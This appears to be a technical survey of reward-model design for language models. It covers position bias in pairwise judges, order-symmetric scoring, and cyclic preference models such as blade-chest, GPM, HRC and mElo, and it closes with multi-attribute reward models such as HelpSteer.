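For text, Xu and colleagues used each model's official prompt and measured accuracy with the responses in the dataset's order, reversed, and in random order. On PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other. A verdict that stays the same after a swap is right both times or wrong both times, so the swap must have changed at least 46.2% of the verdicts. In random order, accuracy was 51.0%, about chance. RRM's prompt tells the model to ignore the order of the responses, but that instruction is evidently not enough to prevent the bias.

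| Model | PPE-IFEval, one order | PPE-IFEval, reverse order | Average spread over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 | 75.8 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek base) | 52.8 | 54.7 | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen base) | 54.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 | 67.2 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 | 71.0 | 1.3 |

RM-R1 is another model that reasons before judging, and Rubric-RM is a predecessor of Rubric-ARM that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across the three orderings. A small spread is encouraging, but a model may still change its verdicts often when the order changes, because changes from wrong to right can offset changes from right to wrong.

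Ordinary chatbots asked to compare two responses are also influenced by the order of the responses, and the position they favor can change. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of text summaries in which the judge's choice depended on their order. In these cases, GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second 794 times and the first once. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The second study is small, but the disagreement suggests that a developer can't measure a model's position bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

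### Making the verdict independent of order

The cheapest remedy is to shuffle the responses during training, as Jiang and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all did. If the chosen response always came first in the data, a model could achieve a perfect training score by learning to answer "1". After shuffling, position no longer predicts the label, and a position effect only adds to the loss. Write L(s) for the loss at preference score s. Because L is convex,

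$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(s+b) + L(s-b)\big] \;\ge\; L(s),$$

so training pushes b toward zero. It does so only on average over the training data, however, and the two orders can still disagree on a new pair. Xu and colleagues credit shuffling for Rubric-ARM's stability, but they compare it with models that differ in other ways too, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Running both orders and averaging the log-odds, as in the worked example, removes the asymmetry exactly for every pair but requires a second pass. By the same inequality, it can't increase the average loss. If A is truly better in the example, the two separate predictions have losses of 0.357 and 0.799, which average 0.578, while the symmetrized prediction has a loss of 0.545. Averaging the probabilities gives nearly the same prediction here, 0.575 instead of 0.580. But for predictions of 0.99 and 0.50, averaging the log-odds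 gives 0.91 and averaging the probabilities gives 0.75. Only the log-odds average fully cancels a position effect that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Jiang and colleagues combined both orders in this way when ranking, even though they had shuffled the training data.

Models that reason usually end with a verdict, not a probability, so averaging across the two orders is cruder. For its benchmark tests, *Open Rubric System* declares a tie when the two orders disagree. When Xu and colleagues use the judge for reinforcement learning, they give a response half a point for each order in which it wins. When they build a dataset for direct preference optimization, they discard pairs with conflicting verdicts. These rules would lose the 58% lean toward A in the worked example. Repeated sampling in each order could recover it, but would take much more compute. Training can also reward the judge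 for reaching the same correct verdict in both orders, which the 2026 survey describes as a way to get more robust rewards, though this doesn't guarantee consistency.

A guarantee has to come from the architecture. The simplest construction takes any joint-input network g and defines the preference score as

$$s(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(A,B) - g(B,A)\big].$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the combined score, whatever g computes. The model can still represent any pattern of preferences, because a g that already reverses sign is left unchanged. The formula is the same as averaging the log-odds, but the developer also applies it during training, so the network learns to make the combined score accurate. Each comparison still takes two passes through the network.

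An encoder could in principle provide the same guarantee in one pass. It would number the tokens of both responses from the same starting point and mark only whether two tokens belong to the same response, not which response comes first. If the same output layer scored each response, swapping the responses would swap their scores and flip the sign of their difference. An ordinary decoder can't do this, because tokens in the second response can attend to the first response but not the other way round.

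The remaining option is to process each response separately and combine the results with a formula that guarantees the score reverses when the responses are swapped. Subtracting two scalar rewards does this but rules out cyclic preferences. Replacing the scalars with vectors can allow cycles and keep the guarantee, but the network still can't compare the responses token by token, as it could if it read them together.

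## The case for embedding each response as a vector that can represent cycles

A preference embedding is a short vector that a network computes separately for each response. The right formula for combining two embeddings can produce preference scores that form a cycle and that reverse sign when the two responses are swapped. Researchers first developed such formulas to predict game results, where a player's chances depend on the opponent's style as well as on overall skill.

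### Blades and chests

Chen and Joachims (2016) describe each player by two vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defense. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, set out two versions of this blade-chest model. The inner-product version scores player a against player b as

$$s(a \succ b) = a_{\text{blade}} \cdot b_{\text{chest}} - b_{\text{blade}} \cdot a_{\text{chest}},$$

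where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The logistic function turns this score into a's probability of winning. The first product measures how well a's attack suits b's defense, and the second how well b's attack suits a's. Since an attack can suit one opponent's defense and not another's, rock can beat scissors and still lose to paper.

The distance version is

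$$s(a \succ b) = \|b_{\text{blade}} - a_{\text{chest}}\|^2 - \|a_{\text{blade}} - b_{\text{chest}}\|^2,$$

so a does better the closer its blade comes to b's chest. Multiplying out the squares gives twice the inner-product score plus f(a) − f(b), where f is the squared length of a player's chest minus that of the blade. The distance version therefore includes an ordinary ranking score as well as the matchup term. Even so, Duan and colleagues report that the inner-product version predicts better in practice.

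In their own model, Duan and colleagues put all of a player's numbers into one vector. They score the interaction of two players with vectors a and b as $a^\top \Sigma\, b$, with another term for each player's overall strength. The matrix Σ must be skew-symmetric, which means that exchanging its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping a and b then reverses the sign of the score. To keep Σ skew-symmetric, they learn an unrestricted matrix M and set $\Sigma = M - M^\top$. The inner-product version of blade-chest is a special case with a fixed Σ that pairs each blade coordinate with the matching chest coordinate.

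### Strength and consistency

The smallest blade-chest model gives each player only two numbers, u and v. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, analyze this case, in which

$$s(i \succ j) = u_i v_j - v_i u_j.$$

If every v is 1, the score is $u_i - u_j$. That is the Bradley–Terry model, which chess players know as the Elo rating. If the v's differ but are all positive, the formula becomes

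$$s(i \succ j) = v_i v_j \left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right).$$

Bertrand and colleagues interpret the ratio u/v as a player's strength and v as consistency. The stronger player is always the favorite, and the result is more reliable when the players are more consistent. These two numbers per player are enough to fit the earlier example, in which A over B and B over C each score 2 but A over C scores only 1. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and consistencies of 1, 4 and 1. Multiplying the two players' consistencies by their difference in strength gives 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2 for A over B, and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for A over C.

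When v can be negative, cycles become possible. Suppose each player is plotted as a point (u, v), and consider the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if the origin lies inside this shape, all the players can be arranged in a loop in which each beats the next, and that if it lies outside, the players form a ranking. These are the only two cases unless the origin falls exactly on the edge, so a single plane can't represent a player who beats everyone in a group whose members beat one another in a loop.

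Adding up the scores from several planes removes this restriction. Any table of preference scores is a sum of scores from such planes, and the planes can be chosen to be orthogonal, so that the lists of u's and v's from different planes have a dot product of zero. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of these planes is a ranking. In a ranking plane, all the points lie on one side of some line through the origin, so some combination of u and v is positive for every player. Two ranking planes would give two lists of positive numbers, whose dot product can't be zero.

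The accuracy of predictions depends on the number of planes. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the win probabilities in simulated games and tested how well each model predicted them. In a game halfway between a pure ranking and a pure cycle, a model with one plane had a mean squared error of 0.034, barely better than Elo's 0.036, while a second plane reduced the error to 0.0025. In a purely cyclic game, the one-plane model was almost exact, while Elo's error was 0.079. On randomly generated games, however, additional planes only fitted noise. In real chess games, the main plane was a ranking when the data included only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. The data for StarCraft II, a strategy game with a reputation for cycles, looked less transitive than chess.

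### How GPM scores two responses

A chess player's two numbers can be estimated from hundreds of games, but a response often appears in only one comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a language model to compute the vector from the text. Their General Preference Model (GPM) processes the prompt and one response, and a small output layer converts the network's final internal state into a vector of 2k numbers. GPM divides this vector by its length, so that every embedding has length one. A second small layer, the scale gate, uses only the prompt and outputs k nonnegative weights, $\lambda_1(x), \dots, \lambda_k(x)$.

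The 2k coordinates form k pairs, each playing the part of one plane in Bertrand and colleagues' model. If response A has the pair $(p_l^A, q_l^A)$ in plane l, its score against B is

$$s(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(p_l^A q_l^B - q_l^A p_l^B\big).$$

In matrix form, this is $(R D v_A)\cdot(D v_B)$. D multiplies each pair of coordinates by the square root of its weight, and R is the skew-symmetric operator, a matrix with k identical two-by-two blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each block replaces a pair (p, q) with (−q, p), which turns it by 90 degrees. In each plane, a response therefore does best against responses a quarter turn ahead of it and scores zero against itself. Some formulas in the GPM paper have the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of the turn. Apart from the order and signs of the coordinates, R is the fixed matrix behind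 the inner-product blade-chest model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea further back, to economists who used skew-symmetric formulas to extend utility theory to cyclic preferences.

The weights can change which response wins. Suppose the first plane favors A by 0.5 and the second favors B by 0.4. If both weights are 1, A wins by 0.1, but if the prompt doubles the second weight, B wins by 0.3.

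Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes can come to represent aspects of quality such as helpfulness or style, although the training data contain only overall preferences. Umer and colleagues describe three planes that roughly separated helpfulness from verbosity, accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. But if each plane only gave the difference between two responses' scores on one attribute, the weighted sum would also be a difference between two scores, one per response. GPM would then be a scalar reward model whose weights depend on the prompt, and it could not represent a cycle. At least one plane must therefore compute something other than a difference in scores for GPM to represent cycles.

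The training loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\tau}\right),$$

with τ = 0.1, a value that Zhang and colleagues tuned on validation data. If the data give the share of people who chose each response, the loss becomes the average over both outcomes, weighted by those shares. The division by τ matters because embeddings of length one can't produce a score larger than the largest weight. With a weight of 1, the most confident prediction would otherwise be σ(1), or 73%, whereas dividing by 0.1 raises the limit to σ(10), or 99.995%. Since this has the same effect as multiplying every weight by ten, the weights in the examples below already include that factor.

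### A cycle on a circle

With one plane, every embedding lies on a circle of radius one, and the score depends only on the angle from one response to the other:

$$s(A \succ B) = \lambda \sin(\theta_B - \theta_A).$$

If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each step from A to B, B to C and C back to A is a turn of 120 degrees, whose sine is 0.866. A weight of 0.80 makes all three scores 0.693, which gives each preference a probability of σ(0.693) = 2/3. GPM can therefore match the cycle among three people exactly, with a loss of 0.637 compared with 0.693 for the best scalar reward. A weight of 1.15 would give the 73% majorities of the attribute example.

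On the circle, a response beats everything in the half circle ahead of it and loses to everything in the half circle behind it. Four responses spaced 90 degrees apart form a loop in which each beats the next and ties with the one opposite. If all responses lie within one half circle, they form a ranking. No half circle contains all three of A, B and C, so a fourth response on the circle can't beat them all.

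### Enough dimensions for any set of preferences

Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM's formula can reproduce any finite table of preference scores if the embeddings have enough dimensions. A similar theorem for games dates from 2018. Let S be the table for n responses, with the score of response i over response j in row i and column j. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their score, so S is skew-symmetric. The proof uses a standard decomposition of such matrices:

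$$S = U\,(D R^\top D)\,U^\top.$$

U is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length one, R is GPM's operator, and D contains the square roots of nonnegative weights. The weights come from the eigenvalues of S, which form imaginary pairs $\pm i\lambda_l$. If $V = UD$ and row i of V is the embedding $v_i$ of response i, then $S = V R^\top V^\top$, so the score of i over j is $(R v_i) \cdot v_j$, as in GPM. Each pair of eigenvalues needs at most one plane, and if n is odd, the leftover eigenvalue is zero and adds nothing, so a table for n responses needs at most n/2 planes, rounded down.

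For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the eigenvalues are 0 and ±1.2i. The decomposition gives three points 120 degrees apart, with a squared length of 2/3 before multiplication by D. Since 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.80, this is the same solution as on the circle.

The proof allows embeddings of different lengths, but GPM's must all have length one. Adding an extra plane fixes this. We can shrink all the embeddings until none is longer than one, and raise the weights to compensate. We can then set each response's first coordinate in the extra plane to the value that brings its embedding up to length one. All the responses point the same way in that plane, so it contributes nothing to any score.

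The theorem provides much less evidence about whether a network can learn such embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler construction with 2n dimensions, which works like a lookup table. Each response gets one coordinate of its own, set to 1, and n others that hold half its score against each response. To compare two responses, the formula looks up the two halves and adds them. Computing such an embedding for a new response requires already knowing how it compares with the rest. GPM has to predict the embedding from the text, and the theorem doesn't establish how many comparisons it needs to do so accurately.

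The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a few planes are enough. A table for 64 responses may need 32 planes, while the GPMs Zhang and colleagues trained had one to four. A model with so few planes can work well only if real preferences have a fairly simple structure. Umer and colleagues used three planes for the Skywork-Reward collection and note that the best number depends on the training data.

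Greater flexibility can make errors larger. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a toy case in which K responses have true scalar rewards and every pair receives the same number of labels. One method estimates each pair's preference separately, and the other estimates a reward for each response by pooling its K−1 comparisons. Estimating pairs separately raises the upper bound on the largest error by a factor of order √K, or about eight for 64 responses.

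This result doesn't apply directly to GPM, which also shares information between comparisons. For 64 responses, a scalar model has 63 reward differences to learn, an unrestricted table has 2,016 scores, and a GPM with three planes has about 320 embedding coordinates that can vary freely. GPM is therefore much more constrained than the table, though more flexible than a scalar reward. The analysis also compares upper bounds on error, and the actual errors may differ by less.

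### Whether Bradley–Terry is a special case

Zhang and colleagues present Bradley–Terry as a special case of GPM, and Huang and colleagues repeat the claim. With one plane, they set each embedding to (r, c), where r is the response's reward and c is the same nonzero constant for every response. The score is then

$$s(A \succ B) = r(A)\,c - c\,r(B) = c\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

which is a Bradley–Terry score when c = 1. But the length of (r, c) is $\sqrt{r^2 + c^2}$, which changes with the reward, while the GPM that Zhang and colleagues describe for training gives every embedding length one.

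With one plane, this constraint rules out an exact match. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 require scores of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. On a circle, the first two conditions make the angles equal, and if each angle is α, the third score is

$$\lambda \sin 2\alpha = 2\cos\alpha \cdot \lambda\sin\alpha = 2\cos\alpha,$$

which is always less than 2. GPM can get close by packing the responses into a narrow arc and using a large weight. With an angle of 0.1 radians and a weight of about 10, the third score is 1.99. Conversely, one circle exactly fits the scores of 2, 2 and 1 that a scalar reward can't represent, with the responses at 0, 75.5 and 151 degrees and a weight of 2.07. On a single circle, neither model contains the other.

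With two or more planes, GPM can reproduce Bradley–Terry exactly if the rewards are bounded. An extra plane brings each embedding up to unit length, as in the adjustment to the theorem. For rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the embeddings could be (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0), (0, 0.707, 0.707, 0) and (−0.707, 0.707, 0, 0). A weight of 2 on the first plane then gives pairwise scores of 1, 1 and 2, which equal the differences between the rewards.

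A GPM differs from a scalar reward model in more than its ability to represent cycles. It also bounds the scores, lets the prompt set their scale, and divides them by τ. Zhang and colleagues report that GPM does better on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary comparisons, but any of these differences could be responsible.

### The cyclic-preference test

Accuracy on ordinary data may barely change when a model misses a cycle. In an example from Duan and colleagues, five players meet in eight matchups. Six matchups, with 15 games each, fit a single ranking, and two matchups, with three games each, contradict it. A transitive model that picks the wrong favorite in those two matchups predicts 64.6% of the games correctly, compared with 66.7% for a model that picks the right favorite in all eight.

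Zhang and colleagues therefore built datasets consisting only of cycles. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several responses each and AI ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of responses that form a loop when each comparison uses a different attribute. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. In each pair, they labeled the response with the higher rating on that pair's attribute as the preferred one.

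Leaving out one of the four attributes at a time produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on each dataset for 50 passes, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters.

| Attributes in the loop | Bradley–Terry accuracy (%) | GPM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6 | 100.0 |
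| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9 | 100.0 |

The Bradley–Terry results resemble random guessing only on the third dataset, although Zhang and colleagues make the comparison more broadly. A scalar reward ranks the responses, so it must get at least one of the three pairs in a complete three-way cycle wrong and cannot exceed 66.7% accuracy on such cycles. The other three Bradley–Terry models came within about five percentage points of that limit, so their gap with GPM comes mostly from the test's design.

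GPM's perfect scores show that a language model can learn cyclic embeddings by ordinary training, which the theorem alone doesn't establish. They provide little evidence that it would recognize a cycle on an unfamiliar prompt. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, and the model could easily have memorized the few hundred training examples in 50 passes.

The cycles also come from the way Zhang and colleagues labeled the pairs. Ratings on any one attribute produce a ranking, possibly with ties, and the cycles appear only because the attribute changes from one comparison to the next. A person might switch criteria like this, but the datasets don't measure how often people do. The datasets also contain no preferences that combine a cycle with a clear winner. When Huang and colleagues added a response that beats the other three, a GPM with one plane failed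 to learn the cycle.

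## The case for separating a ranking score from the cyclic part

Suppose A, B and C still form the loop from the earlier example, and a fourth response, D, scores 4 on correctness, clarity and safety. D is better than the others on every attribute, so the labeler prefers it to all three. A preference model now has to represent both a clear winner and a cycle. Huang and colleagues object that GPM uses the same embedding for both, which may not have enough capacity. They propose the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which gives each response a scalar reward as well as an embedding.

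Huang and colleagues compare human preferences to the board game Stratego. Most of its pieces follow a strict order of rank, but a marshal beats a miner, a miner defuses a mine, and a mine destroys the marshal. They suggest that people similarly rank responses by qualities such as truthfulness and safety, while trade-offs in style create cycles. Their objection to GPM is mathematical and doesn't depend on this hypothesis about people.

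### Why one plane is not enough

With one plane, as the circle example showed, a response beats only those less than 180 degrees ahead of it. D can therefore beat A, B and C only if all three lie less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from D. Any two of them are then less than 180 degrees apart, so the one with the smaller angle from D always wins. If A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C, so the three can't form a cycle. The same argument rules out longer cycles, and it works for vectors of any length, because length affects the size of a score but not its sign.

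A one-plane GPM can therefore get at most five of the six pairs right. It can put D first and rank the other three, which gets one comparison in the loop wrong, or it can keep the loop and let D lose to one of the loop's members.

### What more planes can do

Huang and colleagues prove that two planes are enough for some cycles with a winner. Their construction uses vectors of different lengths, but GPM's unit-length vectors work too:

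| Response | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.707, 0) | (0.707, 0) |
| B | (−0.354, 0.612) | (0.707, 0) |
| C | (−0.354, −0.612) | (0.707, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The first plane contains the loop and has no effect on D. In the second, A, B and C share a point, so they tie with one another, and D beats each of them by the same margin. With weights of 1.6 and 2.83, each preference in the loop has a probability of 2/3, and D has an 88% chance of beating each of the others.

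In their theorem, Huang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle that GPM cannot represent together with a response D that beats all its members. This seems to contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues that GPM's formula can reproduce any finite table of scores. To support their claim, Huang and colleagues space the members of a cycle evenly around a circle and repeat the same coordinates in every plane. D's scores against them then follow a single sine wave, which averages to zero around the circle, so D can't beat them all.

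However, this argument keeps the cycle's embeddings fixed. If they can move, one plane with a larger weight reproduces exactly the same loop and leaves another plane free for D, so the example doesn't establish the claim for two or more planes. If only the winners around the loop matter, and not the margins, two planes are enough for a loop of any length.

A narrower version of the claim holds when the model must match exact scores. Suppose five responses form a loop in which each beats the next by a score of 1 and ties with the other two. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) states that such a loop with an odd number n of members needs n − 1 dimensions, so five members need all four dimensions of a two-plane GPM. Each member's scores sum to zero, and because the embeddings span the space, the embeddings must also sum to zero. D's scores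 against the five members must then sum to zero, so D cannot beat them all.

A third plane solves the problem. The theorem from Zhang and colleagues allows up to half as many planes as there are responses, which gives three for these six. In their result, the number of planes can grow with the number of responses, but a developer has to fix it before training, and the objection applies to that case.

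### Splitting any preferences into two parts

HRC's design comes from a theorem about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Preference scores have this form, since the score of A over B is minus the score of B over A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive part, given by the difference between two ratings, and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every player.

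The rating of response Y is its average score against all the responses, including a score of zero against itself:

$$f(Y) = \operatorname{mean}_Z\, s(Y \succ Z), \qquad c(Y, Z) = s(Y \succ Z) - \big[f(Y) - f(Z)\big].$$

Averaging c(Y, Z) over Z gives f(Y) − f(Y) plus the mean of all the ratings. That mean is zero, because every pair appears in both orders with opposite signs. The split is unique because the zero function is the only difference between ratings that averages to zero for every response.

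Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.693, and D beats all three by 2. D's rating is then 1.5, and the others' ratings are each −0.5. The difference between these ratings accounts for D's lead of 2, leaving a remainder that contains only the loop among A, B and C, with zeros for D.

Preferences can have a cyclic part without being cyclic, as Singh and Davidov point out. In the earlier example, A over B and B over C each score 2, and A over C scores 1. The ratings are 1, 0 and −1, so the transitive part contributes 1, 1 and 2 to these scores. The remainder is a loop of strength 1, which adds to the first two scores and subtracts from the third. The preferences would become cyclic only if the loop were stronger than 2. A model with a cyclic part can therefore correct the strengths that a Bradley–Terry model gets wrong, even if nobody's preferences form a cycle.

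The ratings don't always put the overall winner first. Suppose D beats both A and B by only 0.1, while A beats B by 3. D's rating is then 0.07 and A's is 0.97, so the cyclic part has to reverse their order for D to beat A.

For n responses, the transitive part has n − 1 free parameters and the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. With 64 responses, the transitive part has 63 and the cyclic part has 1,953. A model with a few planes can capture only a small share of the possible cyclic patterns.

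### The same idea in game ratings

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, had already added the two parts together in a rating system called multidimensional Elo, or mElo. Its simplest version gives each player a rating r and two other numbers, a and b, and predicts

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j\big).$$

Training makes the a's sum to zero across players, and likewise the b's. The last two terms then average to zero for every player, so only the rating can reflect a player's average strength. Training also keeps the lists of a's and b's orthogonal to each other and to the ratings.

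The researchers tested mElo on eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle:

| Match | Actual win rate (%) | Elo (%) | mElo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70 | 41 | 72 |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three matches, while mElo predicted the right one in all three. Across all eight programs, mElo reduced the logistic loss from 1.41 to 1.27. Some improvement was to be expected, because mElo fits three numbers per player and Elo fits one.

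Bertrand and colleagues criticize mElo for fixing the transitive part as an average of log-odds. The log-odds are infinite when one player always wins, as in the second match, and the average is undefined when some players have never met. Their model doesn't require the transitive part to be an Elo score.

The split also depends on which players are in the group, as the Bradley–Terry rewards did in the example with five labelers. In an example from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three have an Elo rating of zero. Adding a copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to 63, although no player has become better or worse.

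### How HRC computes a score

HRC uses one language model with three output layers. Two are GPM's embedding layer and scale gate, and the third turns the network's final state for a response into a reward. The score is

$$s(A \succ B \mid x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B) + \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(p_l^A q_l^B - q_l^A p_l^B\big).$$

The sum is GPM's formula, with the same unit-length embeddings. HRC also clips the reward to between −δ and δ, which Huang and colleagues say keeps training numerically stable. The training loss has the same form as a scalar model's, with constants that scale the two parts. The examples below include those constants.

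Suppose D has a reward of 2, A, B and C have rewards of 0 and the embeddings from the circle example, and the cyclic term has a weight of 0.8. The embeddings have length one, so the cyclic term stays between −0.8 and 0.8. D's score against any of the others is therefore at least 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and its probability of winning is at least σ(1.2) = 0.77, wherever its embedding lies. If D lies at the same point as A, it beats A 88% of the time, B 94% and C 79%.

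Huang and colleagues argue that a large enough reward can always outweigh the cyclic part, however complicated the loop. But clipping limits the gap between two rewards to 2δ. HRC can guarantee that D ranks above any loop only if this gap exceeds the largest possible cyclic term, which depends on the weights from the gate.

A large enough GPM can also represent anything that HRC can. Huang and colleagues describe HRC as a GPM with an extra plane, in which a response's coordinates are its reward and a constant. Any advantage over a GPM with the same number of planes must come from how easily the model learns. In HRC, raising D's reward is enough to improve its score against every other response, whereas a two-plane GPM has to learn an arrangement like the one in the table.

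Huang and colleagues tested the gate, the clipping and the length constraint by removing them one at a time from four versions of HRC. The results modestly support these features. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell in nine of the 12 cases, by 0.19 to 1.14 percentage points. All six removals hurt the one-plane versions, but the two-plane version built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better without either the gate or the length constraint. The complete one-plane HRC scored about a point higher than the best scalar model or GPM.

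### Learning a winner and a cycle together

Huang and colleagues tested the objection directly by building three-way loops from UltraFeedback, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and adding a fourth response that beats the other three on the chosen attributes. Each set contains six pairs, three that include the fourth response and three within the loop.

In the first stage of training, accuracy rose from about 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognize the winner. A model that gets the winner's three pairs right and guesses on the other three would score 75%. In the second stage, accuracy rose toward 100% as the models learned the loop. The one-plane GPM failed to learn the loop, as expected from the half-plane proof. HRC with one or two planes finished the first stage faster than a two-plane GPM and ended with higher accuracy.

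The one-plane HRC result is the most informative because HRC's advantage there can't come from a larger output. It computes only three numbers per response, compared with four for the two-plane GPM. A two-plane GPM can also represent a winner with a three-way cycle, so the difference reflects how well each model learned. Still, the data consist entirely of the pattern HRC was designed for, and the loops are as artificial as those in the earlier GPM test.

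### Whether the two parts separate in practice

HRC's cyclic term is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero. With one plane, let m be the average embedding, |m| its length and $\theta_m$ its angle. The cyclic term of response Y, averaged over its opponents, is then

$$\lambda\,|m|\,\sin(\theta_m - \theta_Y).$$

This depends only on where Y lies, so it acts as a second, hidden reward. Huang and colleagues assume that the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, which would make m zero. The length constraint alone doesn't ensure an even spread, because every response could lie at the same point on the circle.

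In a one-plane HRC built on Gemma-2B-it, the average embedding was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, where an even spread would give 0 and identical embeddings would give 1. With a weight of 0.80, the supposedly cyclic part could raise or lower a response's average score by as much as 0.42. Averaging over many prompts doesn't explain the nonzero average, since embeddings that averaged to zero on every prompt would also average to zero overall. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some ranking information, and note that HRC still predicts preferences better than GPM.

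The training loss explains why the parts can mix. It depends only on their sum, so moving some of the ranking from the reward to the embedding costs nothing if the total stays the same. In mElo, the constraint that the a's and b's sum to zero prevents this. A developer could also correct HRC after training. If c(v, w) is the cyclic term for embeddings v and w, then

$$c(v, w) = c(v - m,\, w - m) + c(v, m) - c(w, m).$$

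Subtracting m from every embedding and adding c(v, m) to each response's reward therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. If m is the average embedding for the prompt, the new cyclic part averages to zero, but estimating m requires several responses to that prompt. The correction would matter most when the two parts are used separately, as in DSPPO, the policy training method that Huang and colleagues pair with HRC. DSPPO emphasizes the reward early in training and gradually increases the weight of the cyclic part, so any ranking information in the embeddings would get the wrong weight.

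## The case for scoring several attributes separately

GPM and HRC learn from overall preferences, so the coordinates of their embeddings have no fixed meaning. A multi-attribute reward model instead scores each response separately on several qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Developers can then see why one response beat another. To rank responses, they usually take a weighted sum of the scores, a step called scalarization, and they can change the weights without collecting new labels.

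The three responses from the cyclic example show how much the weights matter. Their scores for correctness, clarity and safety were (3, 1, 2) for A, (2, 3, 1) for B and (1, 2, 3) for C, and unequal weights can put any of them first:

| Weights (correct, clear, safe) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | A, B, C |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | B, C, A |
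| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | C, A, B |

A developer might use the first set of weights for a math problem, the second for a child's question and the third for a question about medicines.

Separate scores can also expose qualities that nobody meant to reward, such as length. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a scalar model on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The model chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was longer. The test shows that length influences the reward, but a scalar reward doesn't show how much of any particular score comes from length.

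### Rating each attribute

The best-known attribute ratings come from NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer* (2023), contractors rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which produced 37,120 samples. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five attributes and collected ratings from 0 to 4 for two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. A higher rating isn't always better. When they used the ratings to steer a language model, they asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 on complexity and verbosity.

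The reward model looks like a scalar one, except that its last layer outputs five numbers instead of one. Training minimizes the squared error between these predictions $\hat r_i$ and the human ratings $r_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big(\hat r_i(x,y) - r_i\big)^2.$$

Training a reward model to predict ratings is ordinary regression and doesn't require a second response for comparison. Ratings also keep information that a binary preference label discards. Ratings of 5 and 1 produce the same label as ratings of 3 and 2, although the first gap is four times as large.

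Wang and colleagues also point out that ratings use one scale for all prompts, whereas the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 4 on one prompt may be no better than a 2 on another. A shared scale helps developers pick the best examples from a whole dataset. Differing zero points don't affect the optimal policy under the KL objective or GRPO's advantages, because a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels out of both.

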